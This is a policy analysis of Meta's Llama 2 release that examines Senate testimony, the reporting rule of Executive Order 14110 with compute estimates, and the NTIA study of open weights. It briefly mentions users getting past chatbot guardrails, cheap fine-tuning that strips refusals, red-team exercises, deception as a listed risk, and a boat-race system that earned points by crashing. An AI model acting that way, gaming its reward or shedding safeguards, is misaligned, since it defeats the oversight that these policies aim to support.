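Warner was unimpressed by the promise to "democratize access", which reminded him of social media executives who had made the same promise and planned to work out the guardrails afterwards. LeCun answered that the AI systems released so far were basic infrastructure and "not particularly useful" until someone customised them for a purpose.

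This fairly describes the Llama 2 base models, but not the chat models Meta released with them, which people could use immediately. Touvron and colleagues wrote that the chat models "may be a suitable substitute for closed-source models". The need for customising is also a weak safeguard against the governments Warner had in mind, since they could do it themselves.

LeCun's main national security argument, made in his written testimony, was that by publishing its current tools, the United States could improve them faster than potential adversaries could "access and build on those models". Anyone can download published weights on the day they appear, so the argument depends on Americans being better at using them.

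Ding thinks a country's ability to spread a technology through its economy matters more for national power than its ability to invent it. He testified that China was much weaker at spreading technology. By his count, 159 American universities met a basic standard for training AI engineers, compared with 29 in China. If he is right, American businesses would probably get more out of a free model than Chinese businesses would.

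That evidence concerns whole economies, but Warner was asking about armed forces and intelligence agencies. An intelligence agency can adapt a model with one good team, even if the rest of the country adopts AI slowly. Ding later said that new technologies also spread slowly through armed forces, which makes the danger less immediate. But he also said that China's reliance on Western companies to open up new approaches was partly holding its laboratories back, and publishing weights makes that reliance less of a handicap.

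Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, told LeCun he was not sure what LeCun was proposing. LeCun replied that government should not require companies to open their models, but should not regulate open models "out of existence" either. He then described a future, perhaps a decade or two away, in which everyone would deal with the digital world through an AI assistant that might be smarter than its user. He said "it has to be open" because such assistants would hold so much of human knowledge that leaving them proprietary would be too dangerous.

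Zuckerberg had told the forum that Meta would reconsider open release if AI systems came close to superintelligence. The two positions are narrowly compatible, because LeCun was describing systems at roughly human level and was partly giving his personal view. But Zuckerberg saw the growing power of models as a possible reason to stop releasing them openly, while LeCun thought it strengthened the case for open release. The senators did not ask which view was Meta's policy.

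### Ding's alternative

Warner asked Ding whether China's military and intelligence services would learn from models that companies had "released into the wild". Ding called it a tough debate. He agreed that openness helps spread basic technology, such as the rules for internet addresses, but he was "less convinced" that openness with a specific, powerful model was the best way to reduce the harms Warner had described.

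Ding preferred OpenAI's approach with ChatGPT. OpenAI kept the weights private and let programmers use the model through an application programming interface (API). Researchers could still experiment with it, but OpenAI could set rules for its use, and Ding thought governments might be able to do so too. He noted that Chinese developers were not allowed to use ChatGPT.

People can get around a national ban by disguising their location or using an intermediary abroad. An API still addresses Warner's concern quite well, because a foreign intelligence agency would be foolish to type its secrets into a system run by an American company, a point Ding did not mention. With Llama 2, the agency can run the model on its own computers and keep everything private, just as a hospital can with patient records.

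With an API, researchers and other outside users cannot see the weights and can lose their access. Ding later mentioned a partial solution. His former colleague Toby Shevlane had proposed that laboratories let outside researchers study copies of a model saved at different stages of training, so that they could watch dangerous abilities develop before the company decided whether to release anything. This would help researchers, but not a small business that wanted to run its own model.

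Warner observed that users had quickly got past the guardrails of ChatGPT, a closed model, "with very little push and pull". He accepted that this was an argument for openness, because openness would let more friendly hackers test a model.

### How LeCun said Meta decided to release Llama 2

Heinrich asked whether Meta's safety team, or any other developer's, could really judge if opening up a model was a good idea. LeCun described what Meta had done, but did not answer yes or no.

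He started with LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to researchers it had vetted. He called this a way for Meta "to test what the system could be used for". He did not mention that the model had leaked within days. The omission is important because Meta had lost control of the model that served as its example of a cautious, limited release.

LeCun also said that open language models had been available for three years and that "the harm has not materialized so far". That record offers some reassurance, but the earlier models were a poor guide to Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues wrote that none of the previous public models, including LLaMA, was a suitable substitute for products such as ChatGPT, and they presented Llama 2 as a possible one. Meta could hardly claim both that Llama 2 was a significant advance and that the earlier models had shown it would be harmless. Harm from open models is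 also difficult to observe.

LeCun then said Meta had curated Llama 2's training data so that "the most controversial, toxic content was eliminated from it". The technical paper contradicts him. Touvron and colleagues wrote that they had cleaned the data more thoroughly than for LLaMA and tried to remove sites known to contain a lot of personal information, but had done no further filtering. They wanted the models to remain useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, which a model can do better if its training data includes examples. They also worried that heavy filtering could remove too much text about particular groups of people.

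An automated classifier rated only about 0.2 percent of the English documents as likely to be toxic, so LeCun would have been right to say that most of the data was clean. Meta had deliberately left the toxic text in and relied on later training to control the chat models, but the base models did not receive that training.

LeCun made a similar mistake about privacy. When Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked about surveillance, LeCun said that because companies trained language models on public data, there was "no possibility of any kind of privacy invasion". Touvron and colleagues confirm that Meta did not use data from its own products. But Meta also removed sites full of personal information from the training data, which would have been unnecessary if public data could not affect anyone's privacy.

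His claim about red-teaming is more believable. He said a group separate from the one that built Llama 2 had spent "thousands of hours" trying to make it produce dangerous or toxic content. Meta had at least 350 testers, so six hours of work from each would have totaled more than 2,000 hours. The group he named, Responsible AI, was independent of the model's designers but still part of Meta.

LeCun then said that Meta had fine-tuned the models "so that whatever was bad was fixed". This was an exaggeration, since testers could still draw rule-breaking answers from the smallest model after the improvements. Meta also had people rate the chat models' answers to roughly 2,000 hostile prompts, and the models did well against competitors. Touvron and colleagues warned that the ratings were subjective and that the content standards probably favoured Meta's own models. They were also much more cautious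 than LeCun, writing that testing could not cover every scenario.

LeCun then said that Meta had distributed Llama 2 "in a limited way" to friendly hackers at DEF CON, an annual hackers' conference in Las Vegas, and that this had provided some assurance that the models were good. The White House had backed a public exercise at the conference, in which more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots from several companies break their rules.

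But DEF CON took place in August, and Meta had released Llama 2 on 18 July. Anyone who accepted the licence could already have downloaded the model before the hackers tested it. The exercise may have taught Meta a good deal about the model, but it cannot have informed the decision to release it. Heinrich had asked specifically about what should happen before a system goes "into the wild", so a listener could easily have thought that the hackers tested Llama 2 before its release.

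LeCun ended by describing a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting faults, and said that enthusiastic developers were sending Meta feedback "all the time". He presented the bounty as a later step, so its timing is consistent with his account.

LeCun never told Heinrich what result would have persuaded Meta not to publish. A company can test a model for thousands of hours without deciding which results would stop its release. Meta delayed the 34-billion-parameter model, but that shows only that it would wait for testing to finish.

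### Alibaba and Llama 2 in China

James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, asked how the committee should think about American companies that work with Chinese ones on AI. LeCun replied that Meta did not operate in China because Chinese rules on user privacy were incompatible with Meta's principles and the Chinese government wanted to control what information circulated. Lankford then asked whether the Chinese technology company Alibaba was a cloud partner of Meta's. LeCun said that Alibaba had installed Llama 2 and offered it through its cloud services outside the People's Republic of China, and that he did not know more.

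LeCun's answer was at best incomplete. Alibaba's cloud division had announced in July that it would support Llama 2 for business customers in China, who could use it to develop their own programs. He may not have known this, since he had just told Lankford that Ding was the better person to ask.

Meta's licence allowed companies to redistribute the models, so Alibaba could host Llama 2 without being Meta's partner in the usual sense. LeCun's word "installed" suggests that Alibaba had acted alone.

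Alibaba ran some of China's most popular shopping apps and may well have had enough users to need Meta's permission under the 700-million-user clause. If so, Meta had either agreed to Alibaba's use of Llama 2 or had grounds to object to it. Lankford did not ask about the clause, although that would have been the most direct way to find out whether the two companies had a deal.

Alibaba's service made Llama 2 easier to use and supplied computing power, but a Chinese company with its own processors could have downloaded the weights without Alibaba's help. The arrangement therefore mattered less for security than the original release, which gave Chinese and American developers the model at the same time.

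Ding told Lankford that the United States could either build a "Fortress America" that let no technology leak to China, or "run faster", accepting some leaks because open exchange helped American companies even more. He favoured running faster and gave the example of satellites, where Washington had relaxed its export controls after realising that Chinese companies were buying parts from Europe and elsewhere instead.

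Lankford objected that satellite parts were finished technology, whereas companies were still inventing AI, and he thought sharing something at "ground zero" was much riskier. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, then drew the opposite lesson from space, saying that a "complete lack of export controls" had let China become a near-equal in that field without paying the full cost of development.

Neither Ding nor Bennet gave enough detail to show who was right about satellites. Both examples are also imperfect comparisons for open weights. Each satellite part has to be made and shipped, so a government can stop the next delivery, but one download of Llama 2 is enough for a whole country. Lankford's objection is the most useful of the three because it depends on how new the technology is. It applies strongly to a frontier model but rather weakly to Llama 2, which was well behind the frontier.

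Lankford also pointed out that Congress could not require the United Arab Emirates, which had produced open models too, to watermark what those models generated.

Watermarks would have been of little use for Llama 2, which produces only text. LeCun told Angus King, an independent from Maine, that companies could hide reliable markers in images, sound and video if the whole industry adopted a standard, but that there was no easy way to hide one in text. He thought the person who posted the text should be responsible for it.

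### Whether companies should judge their own releases

Near the end of the hearing, Warner returned to the process LeCun had described. It seemed appropriate to him, but he thought Facebook would have passed the same kind of test when it was new. Testers would have found that it brought people together, and would probably not have foreseen its effects on mental health or Russia's use of it to interfere in American politics. He asked whether the public should "simply trust the vendors alone".

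LeCun said this was why regulations existed, citing those for driver-assistance systems and software that reads medical scans. Warner replied that Congress had done nothing about social media, even though the companies had said they were willing to accept rules. LeCun argued that social networks had dealt with most of the problems once they appeared, often with AI, and that good people with AI far outnumbered bad ones and had far more resources. Warner concluded that LeCun was still mostly saying "leave it to the enterprises to decide".

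LeCun's examples fit his view of models as infrastructure. If Llama 2 is only a foundation, government can regulate the car or medical device built on it without regulating the model itself. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, had asked earlier why government should regulate AI at all when it already regulated the industries that used it. Ding thought regulating by sector was a good starting point, but that language models were in a "murky area" where the risks were harder to compare.

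Product rules work when a company openly sells something in the United States. A foreign intelligence agency or a scammer adapting Llama 2 sells nothing and applies for no approval, so the last point at which an American regulator could act is the release of the weights, which LeCun did not want regulated.

His argument about the number of good people has a similar weakness. Defenders can use AI to remove terrorist propaganda from Facebook because Meta controls Facebook. Nobody is in a comparable position to monitor every copy of Llama 2.

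Ding and Jensen both wanted some outside scrutiny. Ding pointed out that accidents happen even when everyone means well. In an OpenAI experiment, researchers had trained a system to win a boat race but specified the rewards badly, and it learned to score points by crashing the boat. Jensen suggested something like the Food and Drug Administration for AI, possibly as an extension of NIST, and expected that working out what companies should have to report would take a generation. That would have been too late to inform any decision about Llama 2's immediate successors.

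King complained that everyone was talking about legislation without agreeing on the problem it should solve, and asked the witnesses to send the committee four things Congress should address.

LeCun had already called the White House commitments a "critical step" in his written testimony, where he said that Meta had joined because they reflected things it had been "building into our products for years". If that was true, the commitments may not have changed much at Meta.

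### Military and government use of Llama after the hearing

Warner's prediction that foreign militaries would adopt American models came at least partly true. In 2024, reports emerged that Chinese researchers with military links had built a tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?*, a think-tank commentary, they started from "an earlier Llama 13B" model and added their own parameters. They designed the tool to gather and process intelligence and to inform operational decisions.

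It is unclear whether that model was Llama 2, because the number refers to its 13 billion parameters and both LLaMA and Llama 2 came in that size. The researchers could have downloaded Llama 2 as easily as anyone else, but if they used LLaMA, they probably had a leaked copy and their work did not depend on the July 2023 release.

Meta responded that any use of its models by China's military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. This was correct, but Meta could not make the researchers delete the model. The Foundation for American Innovation warned that America could not keep its lead if the Chinese military could "simply steal our best AI models". This describes the case poorly, whichever version the researchers used, because nobody needed to steal Llama 2 and neither version was among America's best models by 2024.

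ChatBIT would be evidence of harm from the release only if the tool was useful to the Chinese military and the researchers could not have built something similar without Llama 2. Its stated purpose does not establish how well it worked. LeCun had told the committee that language models were "too unreliable" for defence because they could not plan or reason. Jensen disagreed, arguing that even basic models could already help with parts of military planning by retrieving knowledge and discussing a problem with an officer. ChatBIT's stated purpose was close to the use Jensen described.

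The researchers could also have used Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi that was already available. In tests by Touvron and colleagues, Falcon scored 55.4 on the MMLU exam and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 54.8. Falcon had 40 billion parameters and would have needed more computing power, so Llama 2 reduced the computing needed but did not provide an ability that was otherwise unavailable. A military tool based on Meta's 70-billion-parameter model would be better evidence that the release had made a difference, because that model outperformed every other open model in those tests.

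This suggests that ChatBIT did little damage that can be traced to Llama 2. The conclusion is tentative because armed forces do not usually publish their most successful projects, so a tool described in public may not be typical of what they have.

The American government was also using Llama 2, according to Meta. In comments to NTIA in March 2024, Meta (2024) wrote that it had heard from departments and agencies "across the U.S. government" that were building tools on the model to work more efficiently and improve their services. Meta was arguing against restrictions on open models at the time, and its account does not measure how well the tools worked.

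In November 2024, shortly after the reports about ChatBIT, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use and opened its Llama models to American national security agencies and their contractors. This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's advice to the committee that nobody should want language models for defence, although the models had improved in the fourteen months since he gave it.

Jensen had given the senators a reason armed forces might want models they could alter. He said that volunteers and technology workers in Ukraine had retrained image-recognition systems on new drone footage during the fighting, without waiting for an officially certified version. He was not talking about language models or Meta, but any army that has a model's weights can retrain it in the same way, including armies the United States does not want to help.

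## The executive order's reporting rule applied to Llama 2

On 30 October 2023, almost fifteen weeks after Meta released Llama 2, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to make companies report on how they trained, protected and tested their most powerful AI models. This reporting was compulsory, unlike the promises Meta had made in July. But for general-purpose models, the rule applied only above 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The largest Llama 2 model had used less than a hundredth of that, so Meta did not have to report anything about it.

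### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

The reporting rule concerns "dual-use foundation models". The official text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets five conditions for them in section 3(k):

- The developer trained the model on broad data. Meta used 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a mix of public sources.
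- The model generally uses self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without people supplying the answers. The Llama 2 base models learned by predicting the next token in a text. Meta later used people's judgements to make the chat models, but the word "generally" leaves room for that.
- The model has "at least tens of billions of parameters". The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion. The 7-billion version was too small, and the 13-billion version is a borderline case, because "tens of billions" could start at ten or at twenty.
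- The model is applicable across a wide range of contexts. People could use Llama 2 to draft letters, answer questions or write code.
- The model performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The 70-billion-parameter model plainly met all the conditions apart from the one about dangerous tasks, and whether it met that one is harder to judge. The order gives three examples of the danger: making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception. These are only examples, so other serious dangers could count too.

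A developer could not exempt a model from the order's definition by training it to refuse. The definition covers models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" meant to block the dangerous abilities. Meta therefore could not have argued that the Llama 2 chat models were exempt because they declined to discuss weapons. Officials would have had to consider what a chat model could do once someone had removed its refusals. OpenAI's filters on GPT-4, a closed model, would not have exempted it either.

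It is less clear what counts as an "easy" modification. Fine-tuning Llama 2 to stop refusing requests was cheap, and Tristan Harris told senators his team had done it quickly. Teaching the model new specialist biology would have taken far more data and computing power. If that also counted as easy, almost any large model would qualify.

### What companies had to report

Biden gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing "potential" dual-use foundation models, or that had shown an intent to develop them. The word "potential" was necessary because nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. Companies had to tell the government about:

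- their current and planned training, including how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-teaming, and what the company had done to make the model safer

NIST, the standards agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had conducted on four subjects: help with biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the model's use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and its ability to copy itself. Read literally, this interim rule required companies to report test results but not to run the tests.

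If the rule had covered Llama 2, this part would still have been the most useful. Meta had published only a one-sentence summary of its weapons tests, and section 4.2 would have required the company to give officials the results themselves.

The order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them, regardless of their use. The interim threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching it would take roughly 320,000 Nvidia A100s, the type of processor Meta used for Llama 2.

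Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Presidents are better known for using the Act to increase the supply of goods, as Trump did for petrol and diesel in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. But it also lets the president demand information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. When Commerce later proposed a permanent rule, in the Federal Register (2024), it explained that makers of military equipment, satellites and cybersecurity software were starting to rely on AI, so the government needed to know whether powerful models would be available to them, reliable, and safe from attack. It said the government also had to prepare for adversaries using such models.

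This justification is slightly roundabout, since Biden's order was about the dangers of AI and most of Commerce's reasons were about supply, though the point about adversaries covers red-team results fairly directly. The Act's information powers let Commerce ask questions, but nothing in section 4.2 let it delay or forbid a release.

### How far Llama 2 was below the threshold

The Commerce Department had to decide which models were large enough for the reporting rule to apply, and to update that decision regularly. Until it did, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

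A common rule of thumb gives a good estimate of Llama 2's training compute. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore six operations for every parameter and every token:

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

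This is about 1/119 of the general threshold. Meta would have needed to train the same model on about 238 trillion tokens to reach it.

The estimate can be checked against the processor time. Touvron and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter model took 1,720,320 hours on A100 processors. An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second at the precision normally used for training, so the processors could have performed no more than this:

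1,720,320 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 trillion = 1.93 × 10²⁴ operations

The estimate of 8.4 × 10²³ is about 43 percent of that maximum, which is plausible because processors in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Even if every processor had run at full speed throughout, Meta would have used only about 1/52 of the threshold.

These figures exclude the later training that turned the base model into a chat model. To reach the threshold, Meta would have had to use over a hundred times as much computing power on that stage as on the original training, which is highly implausible. Even the combined total for all four Llama 2 sizes, about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, was below the threshold, which in any case applied to each model separately.

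### The biological threshold

The biological rule had a lower compute limit, 10²³, but it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, which are strings of letters representing DNA, RNA or proteins. Llama 2's training compute was more than eight times that limit, but the rule did not cover it because Meta trained it on general text. The public sources Meta used may have included some biology articles and perhaps a few sequences, but these made up only a small part of the data.

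The order does not explain the lower limit. Presumably its drafters thought that a specialised model could become dangerous in biology with much less computing power than a general one, because all its training is on one subject.

Someone could have trained Llama 2 further on protein sequences. If regulators counted all of the model's training, most of the data would still have been text unless the new stage was enormous. If they counted only the new stage, the data would have been biological, but the rule would have applied only above 10²³ operations, well over a tenth of the computation Meta had used. A university laboratory fine-tuning Llama 2 would probably have been exempt either way.

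### Whether Llama 2 met the definition anyway

The definition of a dual-use foundation model in section 3(k) described the models the government was worried about, but it does not mention training compute. A model could therefore meet the definition and still be below the threshold for reporting. If Llama 2 met the definition, the order left a dangerous model unreported.

The evidence suggests that Llama 2 did not have the dangerous capabilities covered by the rule. Harris made the most serious claim, that an altered Llama 2 had given instructions for a biological weapon, but no one is known to have checked whether the instructions would have worked. Dario Amodei, who wanted stricter rules for open models, had said that the risks of those already released were relatively limited. The evidence that Llama 2 could carry out cyberattacks is weaker still, because it did poorly at writing short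 programs and so was unlikely to break into a wide range of computers automatically.

The wording also sets a fairly high bar, because a model has to lower the barrier to weapons "substantially" compared with what non-experts could already do. This is close to a test of marginal risk. A model whose answers only repeated what was on the internet would not meet it.

A stronger argument for including Llama 2 than the one about weapons is that cheap, unlimited text for scams was a serious risk to the economy or public safety. The order's examples do not rule this out, but the fraud would have to be a danger on a national scale, and scammers could already use GPT-3.5, which performed about as well on general tests. Whether the rule covered Llama 2 remains uncertain mainly because Meta did not publish the results of its weapons tests, which section 4.2 was designed to collect.

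### What a report could achieve once the weights were public

Much of the rule works only if a company keeps its weights private. Meta could have reported that it owned Llama 2, but not who possessed it, and describing how it protected the weights would have been pointless after it released them on 18 July. Commerce also could not have had a dangerous ability fixed in copies people had already downloaded.

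Reports would have been more useful before release. Officials who knew that a company was planning a large open model could have questioned its tests, arranged their own with the company's agreement, or tried to persuade it to wait. A later report could still have had some value. For example, if red-teaming had shown that a model was good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, the government could have warned the people who maintained that software.

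However, the timetable in Commerce's proposed rule would have made early warning unreliable. Companies would have notified the department four times a year about activity planned for the next six months. Officials would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. If the rule had covered Llama 2 in 2023, one notice would have been due on 15 July, three days before the release. Even if officials had sent their questions that day, Meta could have answered as late as 14 August, when the model would have been available for almost four weeks. Officials would have learned from earlier notices that Meta was training the model, but not necessarily how it performed in its final tests.

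The public would have learned little either way, because the Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential unless the president finds that withholding them would harm national defence. Confidentiality is reasonable for details of a weapons test or a company's security, but it would also have kept businesses and researchers who downloaded an open model from seeing the results that officials had.

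### The case for and against compute thresholds

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a company can calculate its training compute before training starts, so both it and the government know in advance whether the rule applies. A rule based on dangerous abilities would require someone to test the model first, and in 2023 those tests were immature.

Compute is also a fair guide to general ability among similar models. Meta trained all four sizes of Llama 2 on the same number of tokens, so they differ in compute because they differ in number of parameters. The compute estimates below use the same rule of thumb as before, and the scores come from Touvron and colleagues.

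| Llama 2 base model | Estimated training compute | MMLU, general knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.3 | 14.6 |
| 13 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 54.8 | 28.7 |
| 34 billion (not released) | 4.1 × 10²³ | 62.6 | 24.2 |
| 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 68.9 | 35.2 |

General knowledge rises steadily with compute across the Llama 2 models, but the 34-billion-parameter model did worse at mathematics than the 13-billion one despite using more than twice as much compute. That exception should worry a regulator who cares about one particular ability, such as designing a pathogen.

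A high threshold also spares small developers. In 2024 Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits for models or clusters, all of them rich technology companies. It expected the reports to take these companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. This burden is light, and it removes much of the basis for the complaint that AI rules would crush start-ups and hobbyists.

Critics of the threshold can use the same estimate. Commerce acknowledged that 10²⁶ operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". A reporting rule with so little coverage gives the government almost no information. Defenders can fairly reply that Biden was aiming at the next generation of models, but in that case the rule was not a response to the risks that senators had raised about Llama 2.

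In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, to the department's use of compute thresholds. A fixed threshold becomes less strict each year because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing power. A threshold based on model size has a similar problem. Llama 2 matched or beat Google's PaLM on almost all the tests on which Touvron and colleagues compared them, although PaLM had nearly eight times as many parameters.

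Training compute also doesn't measure a model's safeguards or how people use it. A company can use 10²⁶ operations to train a harmless model, while a swindler can do a lot of damage with a much smaller one. Senator Warner had made roughly this point in July. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, so the most dangerous version of an open model may come from the smallest training run.

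The order and Commerce's proposed rule also worded the compute threshold differently. The order applied it to a "model that was trained" with a given amount of compute, which could include all the compute used on the model since the beginning. A hobbyist who slightly altered a very large open model might therefore have had to report. Commerce's proposed rule applied the threshold to a "training run" and treated fine-tuning as a kind of training. The hobbyist would not have had to report under that rule, but a company might have tried to stay below the threshold by dividing its training into several runs.

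Section 4.2 mostly used its compute threshold to decide which companies should answer questions. On balance, that is a sensible use, although a compute threshold is a poor way to decide which models are dangerous. The weakness was that Biden set the threshold so high that officials would have learned nothing from the rule about any open model Meta released while the order was in force.

### Llama 3.1 405B

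Meta could publish the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 without having to report on the model, because its training compute was below the threshold. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 38 percent of the threshold. The rule of thumb gives the same number of operations.

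The Llama 3 paper describes this as almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, while the estimate above makes it about 45 times. The difference is probably because the Llama 3 paper gives 1.8 trillion training tokens for Llama 2 and the Llama 2 paper gives 2 trillion. Llama 2 is far below the threshold with either figure.

Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 both fell below the 10²⁶ threshold. However, Meta had increased its training compute about 45-fold in a year and needed to increase it only another 2.6 times to pass the threshold. If its compute had kept growing at anything like that rate, the rule would have covered its next flagship model. Meta would have had to report that model before training it, since the rule applied to planned models as well as finished ones.

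### What was reported, and the end of the order

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. It collected some reports but did not publish the answers or name the companies in its later account. Meta may have received the survey because of its plans for larger models, but Llama 2 would not have been a reason to send it.

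In September 2024 the department proposed to turn this single survey into regular reporting. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ and left biological models for a separate survey. A company that had reported once would have had to write to the department each quarter until it had confirmed seven times in a row that it had nothing new to report. Commerce asked for comments by 11 October, particularly on the thresholds, the timetable and how to store such sensitive information safely.

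The rule was still a proposal when Donald Trump returned to office. He rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later he signed another order telling officials to immediately review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Commerce had lost the presidential instruction behind its reporting programme. Trump had not repealed the Defense Production Act, though, so a later president could try to use it in the same way if Congress keeps the Act's information powers in force.

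### Federal reporting in late 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no general federal duty to report on the training or safety testing of AI models. Keith (2026) wrote in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that states were making their own rules "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) likewise says that members of both parties have proposed mandatory safety frameworks for advanced models.

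The nearest federal arrangement is Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) allows developers to let the government examine a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government is to decide which models qualify through classified tests of their cyber abilities, not by training compute. These tests measure danger more directly, but a company cannot determine before training whether its model will qualify. The timing suits open models better than Biden's rule did, because officials would see a model while its developer could still keep it private. But participation is voluntary, so a company that wants to publish its weights without a review can decline.

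The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Anthropic could do that because it controlled access to the model. The same instruction would have had very little effect on Llama 2 once people had downloaded it.

Congress may yet create a reporting duty. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would cover only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to expand its requirements for reporting safety incidents, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

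Anthropic has drafted a bill that would make developers report major safety incidents to Commerce. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the framework behind it covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Adding a financial test protects small developers more reliably than using a compute threshold alone, especially as computing power gets cheaper. The framework would not necessarily have covered Llama 2, even if Meta met the financial test, because Meta would also have had to be training models that the law counted as very large.

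## The executive order's study of widely available model weights

Section 4.6 of President Biden's executive order applied to models like Llama 2 more directly than the reporting rule did, because it ordered a study of powerful models whose weights anyone could download. It did not restrict their release. Biden assigned the study to NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor their risks and be ready to act. The government has not restricted open weights since then, but there is little public evidence that it set up the monitoring.

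### What section 4.6 ordered

The section's first sentence said that open weights could bring "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks". Its one example of a risk was the removal of a model's safeguards, which was possible with the Llama 2 chat models.

NTIA had to ask companies, academics, civil society groups and others about the risks and benefits of these models and how government should deal with them. After consulting the secretary of state and other agencies, it had to send the president a report with recommendations. Biden gave it 270 days, so the report was due on 26 July 2024, a year and eight days after Meta released Llama 2.

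Companies could keep publishing weights while NTIA prepared its report. Meta released several newer Llama models in that time, including its 405-billion-parameter model in the month the report was due.

The only known evidence that Llama 2 prompted section 4.6 is the timing. The White House was preparing the order in the months after the model's release, while senators were complaining about Meta. The section does not name Meta or any model, and no published draft or official's account is known to connect it to Llama 2. The drafters also had other reasons to take an interest in open weights, such as the LLaMA leak and the misuse of Stable Diffusion.

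### The request for comment

NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register on 26 February 2024, almost four months into the 270 days the order allowed for the study, and gave the public 30 days to reply. In *NTIA Solicits Comments on Open-Weight AI Models*, Alan Davidson, who led the agency, said open models could spread innovation by making powerful tools accessible, but "that same accessibility also poses serious risks".

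The agency asked nine numbered questions, most of them with many parts. The main ones were:

- When are weights "widely available"? Is it enough for 10,000 people or organisations to have them, or does it take a million?
- How long does it take for an open model to match a closed one?
- How do the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models, other software and other sources of information?
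- What do open weights do for competition, research, safety and national security?
- Can anyone regain control of weights that are already public, and at what cost?
- What should the government and hosting sites such as Hugging Face do?
- Is 10²⁶ operations of training compute a useful threshold in the long run?

The definition of "widely available" made no difference to Llama 2, but it would have mattered for LLaMA before the leak.

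In its Federal Register notice, NTIA mentioned Llama 2 only in a footnote, about researchers who had found prompts that drew forbidden content from Llama 2's chat model and from ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The notice also listed Meta among six developers of large public models, but little in it suggests that Llama 2 was the study's main subject.

### The arguments in the comments

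NTIA received 332 comments. Most of the organisations it quotes on method wanted it to judge open models by their marginal risk. They included Meta, Microsoft and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group. They did not all expect this method to lead to the same policy.

Meta asked the agency to compare open models with both closed models and older technology. This suited Meta, because it would only have to show that people could do much the same harm without Llama 2, not that the model was harmless. The request was also reasonable, since banning a model achieves little if wrongdoers have equally good alternatives. Databricks, a software company, went further and argued that the benefits of open models outweighed the marginal risks "even at the frontier level". GitHub, which hosts software, thought the available evidence did not justify government restrictions.

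OpenAI gave an example of the control that Amodei had said developers lose when they release weights. OpenAI and Microsoft had detected government-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and disrupted their operations. OpenAI argued that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware.

NTIA pointed out that these hackers had used closed models, and suggested that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available. This weakens the case that open models are the main danger, but OpenAI's point about control still holds, because a hacker who loses access to GPT-4 can switch to an open model, and nobody can cut off access to an open model.

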